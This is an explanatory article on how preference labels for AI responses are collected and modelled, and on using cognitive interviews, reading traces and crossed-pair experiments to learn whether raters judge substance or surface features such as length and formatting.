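# Using cognitive interviews to check why human raters prefer one AI response to another

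## What a preference label records and what it leaves out

Companies that build AI chat assistants have people, called raters, read a request and two responses to it and pick the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label. Developers use large collections of these labels to train models toward the kind of response that people choose, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and to rank finished models against one another. A label records which response the rater chose, but not how the rater decided. The rater may have found a factual mistake in the losing response, or may just have liked the look of the winning one. One way to find out is cognitive interviewing, a set of methods that survey researchers developed to learn how people arrive at their answers.

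In 2026, developers use other signals for this work alongside human labels. Where software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, they can build a comparison automatically by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. AI models also judge responses in place of people. Lambert's introduction to the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. Human data is still a large business. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with labels arriving in weekly batches over some six weeks, and notes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. For tasks that have no automatic check, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies preference labels and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. With a rubric, raters score a response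 against a written list of criteria. Human labels therefore matter most on open-ended work, where it is also hardest for an outsider to tell whether a rater chose well.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. Response A correctly gives about 70 °C, under a heading, with the number in bold and some bullet points about air pressure. Response B gives 85 °C in one plain sentence. Raters often answer on a graded scale. Lambert shows a five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version, from early work at the AI company Anthropic, that allows no ties. If the rater marks A as slightly better, developers commonly reduce that grade to a binary signal before training, leaving only the request, the two responses and a mark showing that the rater preferred A. This doesn't mean that A is good, because a rater can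 produce a usable label from two wrong answers.

A reward model then learns from these records. It takes a request and a response and returns a number, and developers use that number to guide the training of another model. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of response A to request $x$, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

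$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The predicted probability that a rater will choose A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. If a half-trained reward model gives A 1.2 and B 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the probability of choosing A is 0.69. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.37, compared with 1.17 for B. When the rater chose A, widening the gap to 1.5 raises the probability to 0.82 and cuts the penalty to 0.20. Over many thousands of labels, adjustments like this make the scores better fit the raters' choices, and developers then train the assistant to write responses that score highly.

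Suppose two raters compare the Everest pair. One looks up the boiling point, while the other skims both responses and feels that A is more thorough. Both pick A. Their records are identical, the penalty is 0.37 both times, and the reward model changes in the same way. The formula includes the request, the two responses and the choice, but not the reason for it. The winning response had the correct number, a heading, bold type and bullet points, so the reward model could learn to favor any of them. If the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer, scoring longer responses higher lowers the penalty, whether or not any rater would defend length as a criterion. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative that trains the assistant on the labels without a separate reward model, uses the same records and so also lacks the raters' reasons.

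### Substance and surface

The two raters responded to different things. Substance is what the task asks raters to judge, such as correctness, completeness or soundness of argument. A surface feature is any other property of a response that can sway their choice, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. In the Everest pair, the temperature is substance and the bold type is a surface feature.

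Which features count as superficial depends on the task, so there is no fixed list. If the user had added "one sentence, please", brevity would be part of the request and A would fail on substance. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Initial letters are normally superficial, but here they determine whether the response did what the user wanted.

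Users also want different things that they don't state in their requests. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, searched the written feedback in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated AI responses in late 2023. Using search rules that miss many indirect requests, they found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter responses and 24% asked at least once for longer ones. A rater who prefers the longer of two answers may have been swayed by its length or may have wanted the detail.

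### How much surface features move raters

By 2023 a single overall score was the standard way to evaluate open-ended text. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined which properties of a response that score captured. They gathered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most from four language models of the time and the rest from human-written references. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error. The "formatting" error covered only failures to meet a length or format that the prompt had asked for, so it counted as substance in the sense above. A separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusing a reasonable request was associated with the largest drop in score. Factual errors and misstatements of the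 user's material were associated with much smaller drops.

In one test, crowdworkers rated responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the responses irrelevant but did not change whether their facts were true. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them than in responses shown with the right prompt, which suggests that a bad overall impression affected their judgment of accuracy, which should have been separate.

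Another experiment varied the tone of 1,500 outputs, using hidden instructions to make the models sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Such instructions might also change how many errors a response actually contains, so the three researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The share of outputs with a factual error was as follows.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' own count |
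|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious text, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive text. The researchers' counts are a rough standard, because Hosking and colleagues concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased, and 300 outputs over five conditions (two of which varied the complexity of the language) leave only about sixty per condition. Still, it is hard to explain two counts moving in opposite directions by noise in one of them. Tone here changed how well people judged the substance, which is worse than if it had only made the responses more appealing.

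The crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave an overall score at the end. For almost every type of error, these scores tracked the errors more closely than the scores from the group that had seen no checklist. Average scores barely moved; for one model they went from 3.76 to 3.77. Hosking and colleagues interpret the closer tracking as priming, meaning that the checklist changed what people weighed, which is a concern for any attempt to ask raters about their judgments. They are probably right, but the comparison somewhat overstates the effect because the same people in the checklist group supplied both the errors and the scores, and a person's own judgments tend to be consistent with each other.

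The models in that study are now several generations old. A 2026 experiment on length used much stronger models and much more expert raters. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal work at three levels of quality for 30 tasks, and practising lawyers compared the results. The better document was almost always longer, so a preference for quality and a preference for length predicted the same choices. To separate the two preferences, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after the model had rewritten the weaker document to be longer than the better one by roughly as much as it had been shorter. If the better document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the new target was 2,600.

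The lawyers had preferred the better document 70.3% of the time. After the rewrite they preferred it 43.7% of the time, a drop of 26.7 points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1). If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, then length contributed half the drop, about 13 points, to the original 20-point lead over chance, and everything else contributed 7. Yang and colleagues decline, with some justification, to call the 13 points bias. A longer legal memo may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a document to a new word count changes more than its length.

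Large collections of votes give smaller figures. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous models. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a score for each AI model, then added terms for the differences between the two responses in formatting, length and language. With all these terms included, one standard deviation more bold text went with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more length with 8.3% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, these correspond to win rates of about 52.6% and 52.0%. The effects are small, but the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten or more places on the leaderboard. When prompts were roughly sorted by type, code blocks went with winning on coding requests and with losing on writing requests. Chen and colleagues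 also found that longer responses received higher ratings in PRISM. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation more length went with 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale, and more lists and headings with 1.93.

Some studies find little sign that human raters favor longer or more formatted responses. In the preference data used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged about three words longer than rejected ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that two people who each compared 30 pairs chose the version with markdown formatting in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which is not distinguishable from chance, while four of five AI judges chose it far more often. So a surface effect found in AI judges should not be assumed to hold for people without checking, and an effect found in lawyers weighing long memos may not hold for casual users reading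 short answers.

Length can also change what people notice, as tone did in the study by Hosking and colleagues. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants answered questions with an AI response in front of them. When that response was wrong, they still answered correctly an estimated 54% of the time if it was medium-length, compared with 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long.

The vote data cannot show whether bold text wins votes or better answers happen to use more of it. Zilinskas and colleagues found that their adjusted ranking matched outside tests of capability no better than the raw ranking did, and the public release included no user-reported reasons that they could link to the votes.

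### Cognitive interviewing

Survey researchers met this problem well before AI developers did. A ticked box on a questionnaire does not show what the respondent took the question to mean. In the 1980s, as QRCA Views' *Cognitive Interviewing 101* (2026) recounts, cognitive psychologists developed a framework for the problem called Cognitive Aspects of Survey Methodology, and cognitive interviewing grew out of it. Before a questionnaire goes to its full sample, an interviewer takes a small number of people through it and finds out how they understood each question and how they got to their answer. US agencies such as the Census Bureau do this regularly. (Police forces use a different technique with the same name, which psychologists devised in 1984 to help eyewitnesses remember more of a crime.)

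Cognitive interviewing rests on a four-stage account of how people answer questions, which the textbook *Cognitive Interviewing Practice* credits to Roger Tourangeau's 1984 work. A person understands the question, recalls relevant information, uses it to form a judgment and fits that judgment to the available answers. Survey researchers developed this account for questions about people's lives and opinions, but it also fits preference tasks fairly well, and a response's surface features can influence the rater's choice in a different way at each stage.

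To understand the question, a rater mostly has to work out what "better" means. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who gave only overall scores to imagine being the user and to ask how happy they would be with each response. A rater who follows that instruction correctly may reward a pleasant tone. Recall covers what the rater knows or can look up about air pressure and boiling points, and what they remember of one response while reading the other. A rater who knows nothing about the subject and looks nothing up has little to judge by except style and formatting. At the judgment stage, the rater weighs what they have noticed, perhaps a correct figure against a clumsy explanation. At the response stage, a rater who finds the two answers equal still has to pick one if the scale doesn't allow ties, and may choose based on the bold type.

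Raters can choose A because they misread "better", because they lacked the knowledge to judge, or because they had no way to record a tie. The label is the same in each case, but the fixes differ. Clearer instructions would help the rater who misread "better", but not the one who lacked knowledge. That case needs a more expert rater or time to check, and the third needs a scale that allows ties.

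*What do you think it means?*, a guide to cognitive interviewing for health researchers, divides the method as used in surveys into thinking aloud, where the interviewer mostly observes, and probing, where the interviewer asks follow-up questions such as "You hesitated to answer, can you tell me why?" For preference labels, researchers can use three tools. In a think-aloud, raters voice their thoughts while comparing the responses, without stopping to explain them. In a retrospective interview, an interviewer asks raters after the judgment how they made it, often using the responses or a replay of the session as a reminder. A written rationale is a reason that the rater writes or selects alongside the label. Researchers can use the same tools with the human judges in scalable oversight, which refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Interviews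 and written rationales yield stated reasons, meaning what raters say decided their choice. Psychologists have doubted for decades how closely these match what actually decided it.

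## Turning "substance or surface?" into a question that can be tested

Asking whether a rater judged substance or surface combines three questions: what the rater thought the criterion meant, what they paid attention to, and what caused their choice. Doubts about stated reasons apply more to some of these questions than to others. A rater comparing the Everest answers may have understood that "better" meant more accurate, and may have read both temperatures, but still chosen the formatted answer because its bullet points made it look well researched. An interviewer who asked that rater only about the word "better" would not discover this problem.

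### Meaning, attention and cause

An interview is the most direct way to learn what a rater took the criterion to mean. When asked to pick the more helpful response, one rater may look for information and another for emotional support. Most people can put a criterion in their own words, or say how they would apply it to a new example, without having observed how they made their decision. Researchers sometimes leave the criterion open on purpose. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to judge the "quality" of responses without defining it, to encourage personal interpretations. The labels alone do not show which interpretation each rater used.

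Researchers can observe what raters pay attention to instead of relying on what they report. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs and had raters uncover it with the mouse, recording what each person read and for how long. In 54% of trials the raters went back to a part they had already left, most often the response they ended up choosing. They also tended to skip the later parts of responses. Such a record can rule out a reason for a preference, since a rater who never uncovered the last paragraph did not reject the response for a mistake in it. It is much weaker evidence of what the reason was. One rater lingered over the remark that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is "it's used as a weapon", then chose the response that contained it. The rater may have enjoyed the remark, or may have chosen the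 response despite being puzzled by it.

Blurring also makes skimming harder, so the method probably understates the influence of features raters normally take in at a glance, such as layout. Eye tracking leaves the text visible. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked 24 people and found that they read the responses they preferred differently from the ones they did not. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) logs gaze and mouse position about every 0.1 seconds, and randomly tells the AI models to answer in bullet points to check whether layout changes where people look.

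Showing what caused a choice is harder. Bold type caused a rater's choice if the rater would have chosen differently had the type been plain and everything else the same. Interviews and reading records can't show what the rater would have chosen in that case, so testing this requires changing the type and seeing what raters choose. The reasons raters give can still suggest what to change.

### Whether there is a preference to explain

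All of this assumes that the rater had a preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that raters often have none. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper starts from a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same survey question months apart. From this and later work on judgment, it derives four kinds of response. The table gives an example of each, in which one rater scored the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale.

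| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task demands it | A stock greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | 4 |
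| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with the user about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 | 1 |

The scheme matters because each kind should be handled differently. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or down-weight non-attitudes, ask better questions where raters construct preferences on the spot, and fix the task where it produces artifacts. They would use only genuine preferences at full weight in training.

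The examples come from PRISM, the 2023 ratings dataset described earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of a rater's shifts in score. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. However, the responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the rest, the rater was scoring different text, which may have deserved a different score. The rate was 55% in an appendix that used a much wider pool of pairs, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

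The strictest comparison required the same prompt, response and AI model, which left the 44 cases in the table, with score gaps of 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues coded each case for the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria for judging it conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They then assigned a category by judgment rather than by a fixed rule, and they acknowledge that other researchers might decide borderline cases differently. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Because generic content was one of the marks by which they recognised a non-attitude, this result was almost guaranteed, and it is weak support for their conclusion that the categories are meaningful. They also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the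 25 non-attitudes among them are no guide to how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

The second analysis tested the effect of wording. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather given as an example of a 0. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 comparisons between two scores from the same rater. They considered three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. For these pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of comparisons, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

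In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, and in 7.9% of comparisons the rater scored it more than 15 points lower than the milder one. (The main text and the appendix define "consistent" differently for these four pairs, so only the count of reversals is reliable.) One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. In the reactor pair, the average score fell from 79.6 to 64.7 with the rewording, so those two prompts may not have been equivalent. In a pair about looking for security flaws in an app, the averages were almost equal, yet 22.2% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, which is better evidence of unstable judgment.

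### What filtering out inconsistent raters does

The paper's most quotable result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It rests on another measure of inconsistency. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues computed

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores picked at random}}$$

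A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than raters above it, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient, so their inconsistency will not average out. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so developers could not screen for it in advance.

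A less worrying explanation is that some of the inconsistency measured by the ratio may come from raters distinguishing mild prompts from severe ones. Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful. A rater who carefully makes that distinction within a theme will have a higher ratio and a lower average than one who scores everything about self-harm at 90.

The 18.6% is hard to reproduce from the appendix. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the line between harmful and not. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, compared with drawing from all raters. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Seventeen of 150 is 11.3%. The published figure looks like the sum of the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Drawing from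 a random half would probably flip some borderline prompts too, but the simulation didn't include that comparison. They also say in the abstract that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a reward model could absorb the noise if developers added a reliability term for each rater. They reply that a single noise term should not cover both non-attitudes, which carry no information, and constructed preferences, which carry some. They also answer the objection that raters are simply inattentive, replying that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. But when someone scores the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100, boredom seems as good an explanation as the lack of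 an attitude, and a developer would discard the scores either way.

They answer the objection that current training works well enough by pointing out that averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, but they concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model. They also accept that human feedback may become less central as developers turn to rewards that software can check, but note that safety training and personalisation still depend on it. On expense, they argue that repeating even a small share of items gives useful warning.

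### How often raters repeat a choice

PRISM and PluriHarms contain scores for single items. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people prefer AI responses that draw on their personal history, includes a small retest of choices between two responses. Participants compared two responses to their own past queries, one written with access to that history and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They favored the same response in 51 pairs (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called a response "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%).

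With only 29 comparisons, the figure for slight preferences is compatible with values from about 40% to 75%. The researchers still thought it was low enough that they tested their model only on the "much better" judgments. The same caution applies to interviews, because a rater may give a fluent and sincere reason for a slight preference that they would have reversed by the end of the week. Repeating a few pairs before the interviews helps show which choices are stable enough to be worth explaining.

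Raters' judgments can also change with the form of the question. In a study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, each person judged the same 40 pairs of responses twice, once by scoring the responses separately and once by choosing between them. A person's two verdicts matched 60% of the time, ties included. Two different people who both chose between the responses agreed 59% of the time, although after correcting for chance, people agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that scoring and choosing measure different things.

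Some judgments are far more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, though, and similarity is probably easier to judge than which response is better.

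### Consistent for the wrong reason

A rater can pass all of these checks and still be judging the wrong thing. Suppose a developer wants responses that comfort distressed users, and asks raters to choose the more "helpful" one. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will choose the more informative response on different days, whatever the wording or the order of the pair. This rater has a genuine preference by the tests of Ghafouri and colleagues, but it is a preference for information rather than comfort. Ghafouri and colleagues say that consistency checks cannot detect this problem, and that finding it takes interviews or comparisons between groups of raters.

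The usual way to compare groups is differential item functioning analysis, which psychologists developed for tests and questionnaires. It looks for items that groups answer differently even though they answer the other items alike. If nurses and engineers agree about most pairs but disagree when one response offers more comfort and the other more information, the two groups may be reading "helpful" differently. The analysis can detect a misreading only if it differs between groups that the researcher thought to record. If every rater misreads the word in the same way, the analysis will find no difference, whereas an interviewer could notice the misreading after talking to the first few people. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters as part of the most expensive of their three levels of checking.

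Surface features raise the same problem, because someone who always picks the longer response will make the same choices on a retest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, extra headings and greater length were the two strongest predictors of "much better" judgments, the more repeatable kind, ahead of how relevant the user's history was to the query. Researchers therefore need to test the reasons for stable choices as much as for unstable ones.

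### Building crossed pairs

Ordinary preference data rarely allows such a test, because differences in substance and surface tend to occur together. In the legal comparisons by Yang and colleagues, the longer document was also the better one 99.3% of the time. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from a common training set and found that when only one response used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. They might have liked the formatting, or the responses with lists might have had better content.

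To break the link with crossed pairs, the researcher picks one substantive property and one surface feature, then edits responses so that each varies without the other. For the Everest question, these could be the temperature and the formatting. The correct plain response might read: "Water boils at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest. The air pressure there is about a third of that at sea level." The wrong version only changes 70 to 85. The formatted versions keep every word but set the sentences as bullet points, with the temperature in bold. The four responses are shown below.

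| Pair | One response | The other response |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting favors the correct answer | 70 °C, formatted | 85 °C, plain |
| Formatting favors the wrong answer | 70 °C, plain | 85 °C, formatted |
| Only the temperature differs | 70 °C, plain | 85 °C, plain |
| Only the formatting differs | 70 °C, formatted | 70 °C, plain |

Raters who do well when the correct answer is the formatted one could be choosing it for its substance or its formatting. Comparing the two pairs in which the correct answer is plain is more informative. Over many sets like this one, some raters will pick the correct answer when both responses are plain but switch to the wrong one when it is formatted. They were able to catch the error, but formatting outweighed it. Others will do no better than chance when both responses are plain, then choose the wrong one when it is formatted. They couldn't tell which answer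 was right, so they relied on formatting.

The pair that differs only in formatting has no wrong answer. A rater who finds bullet points easier to read can reasonably prefer them, and the scale should allow a tie.

Length is much harder to edit in isolation than formatting, which can change while the words stay the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length edit with a short sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds a recommended 30 minutes a day, a mention of the hormone cortisol and a claim that people "may" benefit, so it also differs in information, jargon and confidence. To limit such side effects, they had an AI model rewrite the response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration. Researchers compare these two rewrites rather than using the original, so that any other changes the model tends to make when rewriting affect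 both texts.

Software can catch the crudest editing errors. *DynaCF* (2026), which describes edited responses for training reward models, rejects an edit that shares too few words with the original and, in structured domains, one that drops any of the original's numbers. The same checks would suit surface edits in crossed pairs, but a substantive edit such as changing 70 to 85 has to break the number rule.

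After that, experts who did not write the edits should check them. In each pair that differs in substance, they need to agree on which answer is correct. In each pair meant to differ only in surface, they need to agree that the two texts say the same thing. The reactor prompts show the risk of leaving this to one person. It also helps to measure the edited property directly. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) used edited image descriptions to separate length from specificity, and ran one experiment on which descriptions people preferred and another on how specific people found them.

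Raters who recognise a test may read more carefully, so the pairs should look like ordinary work and sit among ordinary items. Two nearly identical answers about Everest would stand out if every other pair came from different AI models, so some of the ordinary items should be near-duplicates too. Each rater should see only one pair from any set, because someone who has seen the Everest question with 70 and 85 side by side will remember it. With many sets, the researcher can rotate the versions so every rater sees all four kinds of pair on different questions. The researcher can also randomise which response appears on the left.

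A modest edit to a response's surface may be enough, and raters are less likely to notice it than an extreme one. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest (at most 337 words) and 65.7% of the time when it was largest (962 words or more). If the amount of extra length drove their choices, the larger gap should have had more effect. They may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was.

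## How accurately people can report why they chose

The value of an interview depends on whether raters know what influenced them. Crossed pairs can show that formatting changed a rater's choice, but not whether the rater knew it. Psychologists have argued about how well people know their own reasons since *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) concluded that people often know very little about them.

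### Four pairs of identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the right-most one almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no. The researchers found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the garments.

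Their explanation was that people asked for a reason work out what would plausibly make someone choose that item, rather than remembering how they decided, and that this feels to them like looking inward. They would cite a stocking's knit rather than its place on a table, because only the knit is a plausible reason to prefer it. If this is right, an outsider who knows only the outline of the situation should give the same reasons as the person who chose.

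Nisbett tested that prediction with Nancy Bellows, in an experiment fairly close to a rater's job because it involved reading a long document. Participants read an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities, then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. The researchers compared ratings across the versions to measure each fact's actual effect. Participants' reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.94 for intelligence, but at −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility.

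Outsiders who never saw the application were just as accurate about intelligence (a correlation of 0.98) and did no better on the other judgments. Most people know that good credentials make a person seem intelligent, so both groups could be right without any insight into the actual judgment. The figures are rough because each correlation was calculated from only five pairs of averages.

People can also name a reason that had no effect. In another of the studies, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Similarly, a rater could praise a response for its worked example when the example had no effect on their choice.

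The most worrying of these results for preference labels involves two filmed interviews with a teacher who had a European accent. He acted warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version found his accent and appearance irritating, and said these had made them like him less. In fact, their dislike of him had lowered their opinion of his accent and appearance, which were the same in both films. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that crowdworkers marked more factual errors in responses that were merely irrelevant. If an interviewer had asked those crowdworkers why they disliked a response, they could have sincerely answered that it contained errors.

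### Causes and processes

Nisbett and Wilson raised several objections themselves. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who mentioned the knit could have been partly right. Nisbett and Wilson also had not tested anyone told beforehand to pay attention to how they decided.

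The stocking result also describes shoppers as a group. Some of those who chose the right-most pair would have chosen it wherever it lay, and there is no way to tell from the data which ones. So the study cannot show that any particular shopper gave a false reason.

*Telling Just What We Know*, published in the journal *Philosophy* in December 2025, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. It also argues that they mistake reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, for introspection. For example, a shopper might feel each pair in turn, find the last one silkiest and choose it. Its position may have caused that impression, but a shopper who reports those steps has still described the process correctly.

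The distinction defends introspection well, but it doesn't help an interviewer much. A rater who says that the formatted Everest answer "seemed more thorough" may be describing the process perfectly, but the developer still needs to know whether the bullet points made the answer seem thorough. Any interview held after the judgment also relies on looking back, which the article separates from introspection.

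### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons for a choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

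Participants spotted 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants were no better at spotting swaps when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

People explained the swapped faces as readily as the ones they had really chosen. Judges who did not know which explanations were for swapped faces found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped face had, so those features could not have been the original reason. Others fitted only the original face, so people evidently remembered something about their real choice. For example, one person who was shown a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

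### Swapping raters' choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people labeling preferences, alongside experiments on AI judges and reward models. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of short responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the pairs, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For each person, four of these ten pages showed the response they had rejected. The page did not show the other response or say whether the one shown had been A or B.

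Two AI models independently coded the justifications and agreed on every case. They counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the response was not the one they had selected; criticising it was not enough. Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps and missed 91% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). The interval treats the swaps as independent, but they came from 50 people, 39 of whom detected none, so the true uncertainty is greater.

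Other AI models, which could see both responses, then judged which one each justification was about. A manual check changed three of their judgments, and a second round of AI coding changed 13.

| What the justification drew on | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the participant objected to the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response contained |
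| The response they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one of the 42 cases, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed them the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and they praised its "specific and accurate information". An interviewer would probably have recorded this praise as a judgment about the response's substance.

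The table is more encouraging than the 91% figure. In 69 of the 111 justifications whose content could be traced to one response, that response was the person's original choice. Wu treats these 69 as a sign of implicit memory, though some may also have come from people who knew what they had chosen and ignored the mistake on the page.

Altogether, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven people objected at least once, though they caught only 18 of their 44 swaps. Nine more never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

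The experiment shows that a justification's fluency is not evidence that it gives the original reason. The justifications participants wrote for swapped responses matched their genuine ones in length and timing, and in at least 42 cases the stated reason could not have been the real one.

A rater who defends a swapped answer may still have had a good reason for the original choice. For example, a rater could look up the boiling point of water on Everest, correctly choose the 70 °C answer, lose track of which answer was which and then defend the wrong one. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close to a tie. People can easily miss a swap between two responses they hardly distinguished, and they lose little by accepting it. Wu also notes that professional labelling platforms often keep both responses on screen,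 which would make a swap much easier to spot.

### Noticing without saying so

Wu argues that whether raters noticed a swap and kept quiet doesn't matter for training, because developers record only the label. But it matters a lot to an interviewer, who could ask raters whether they noticed.

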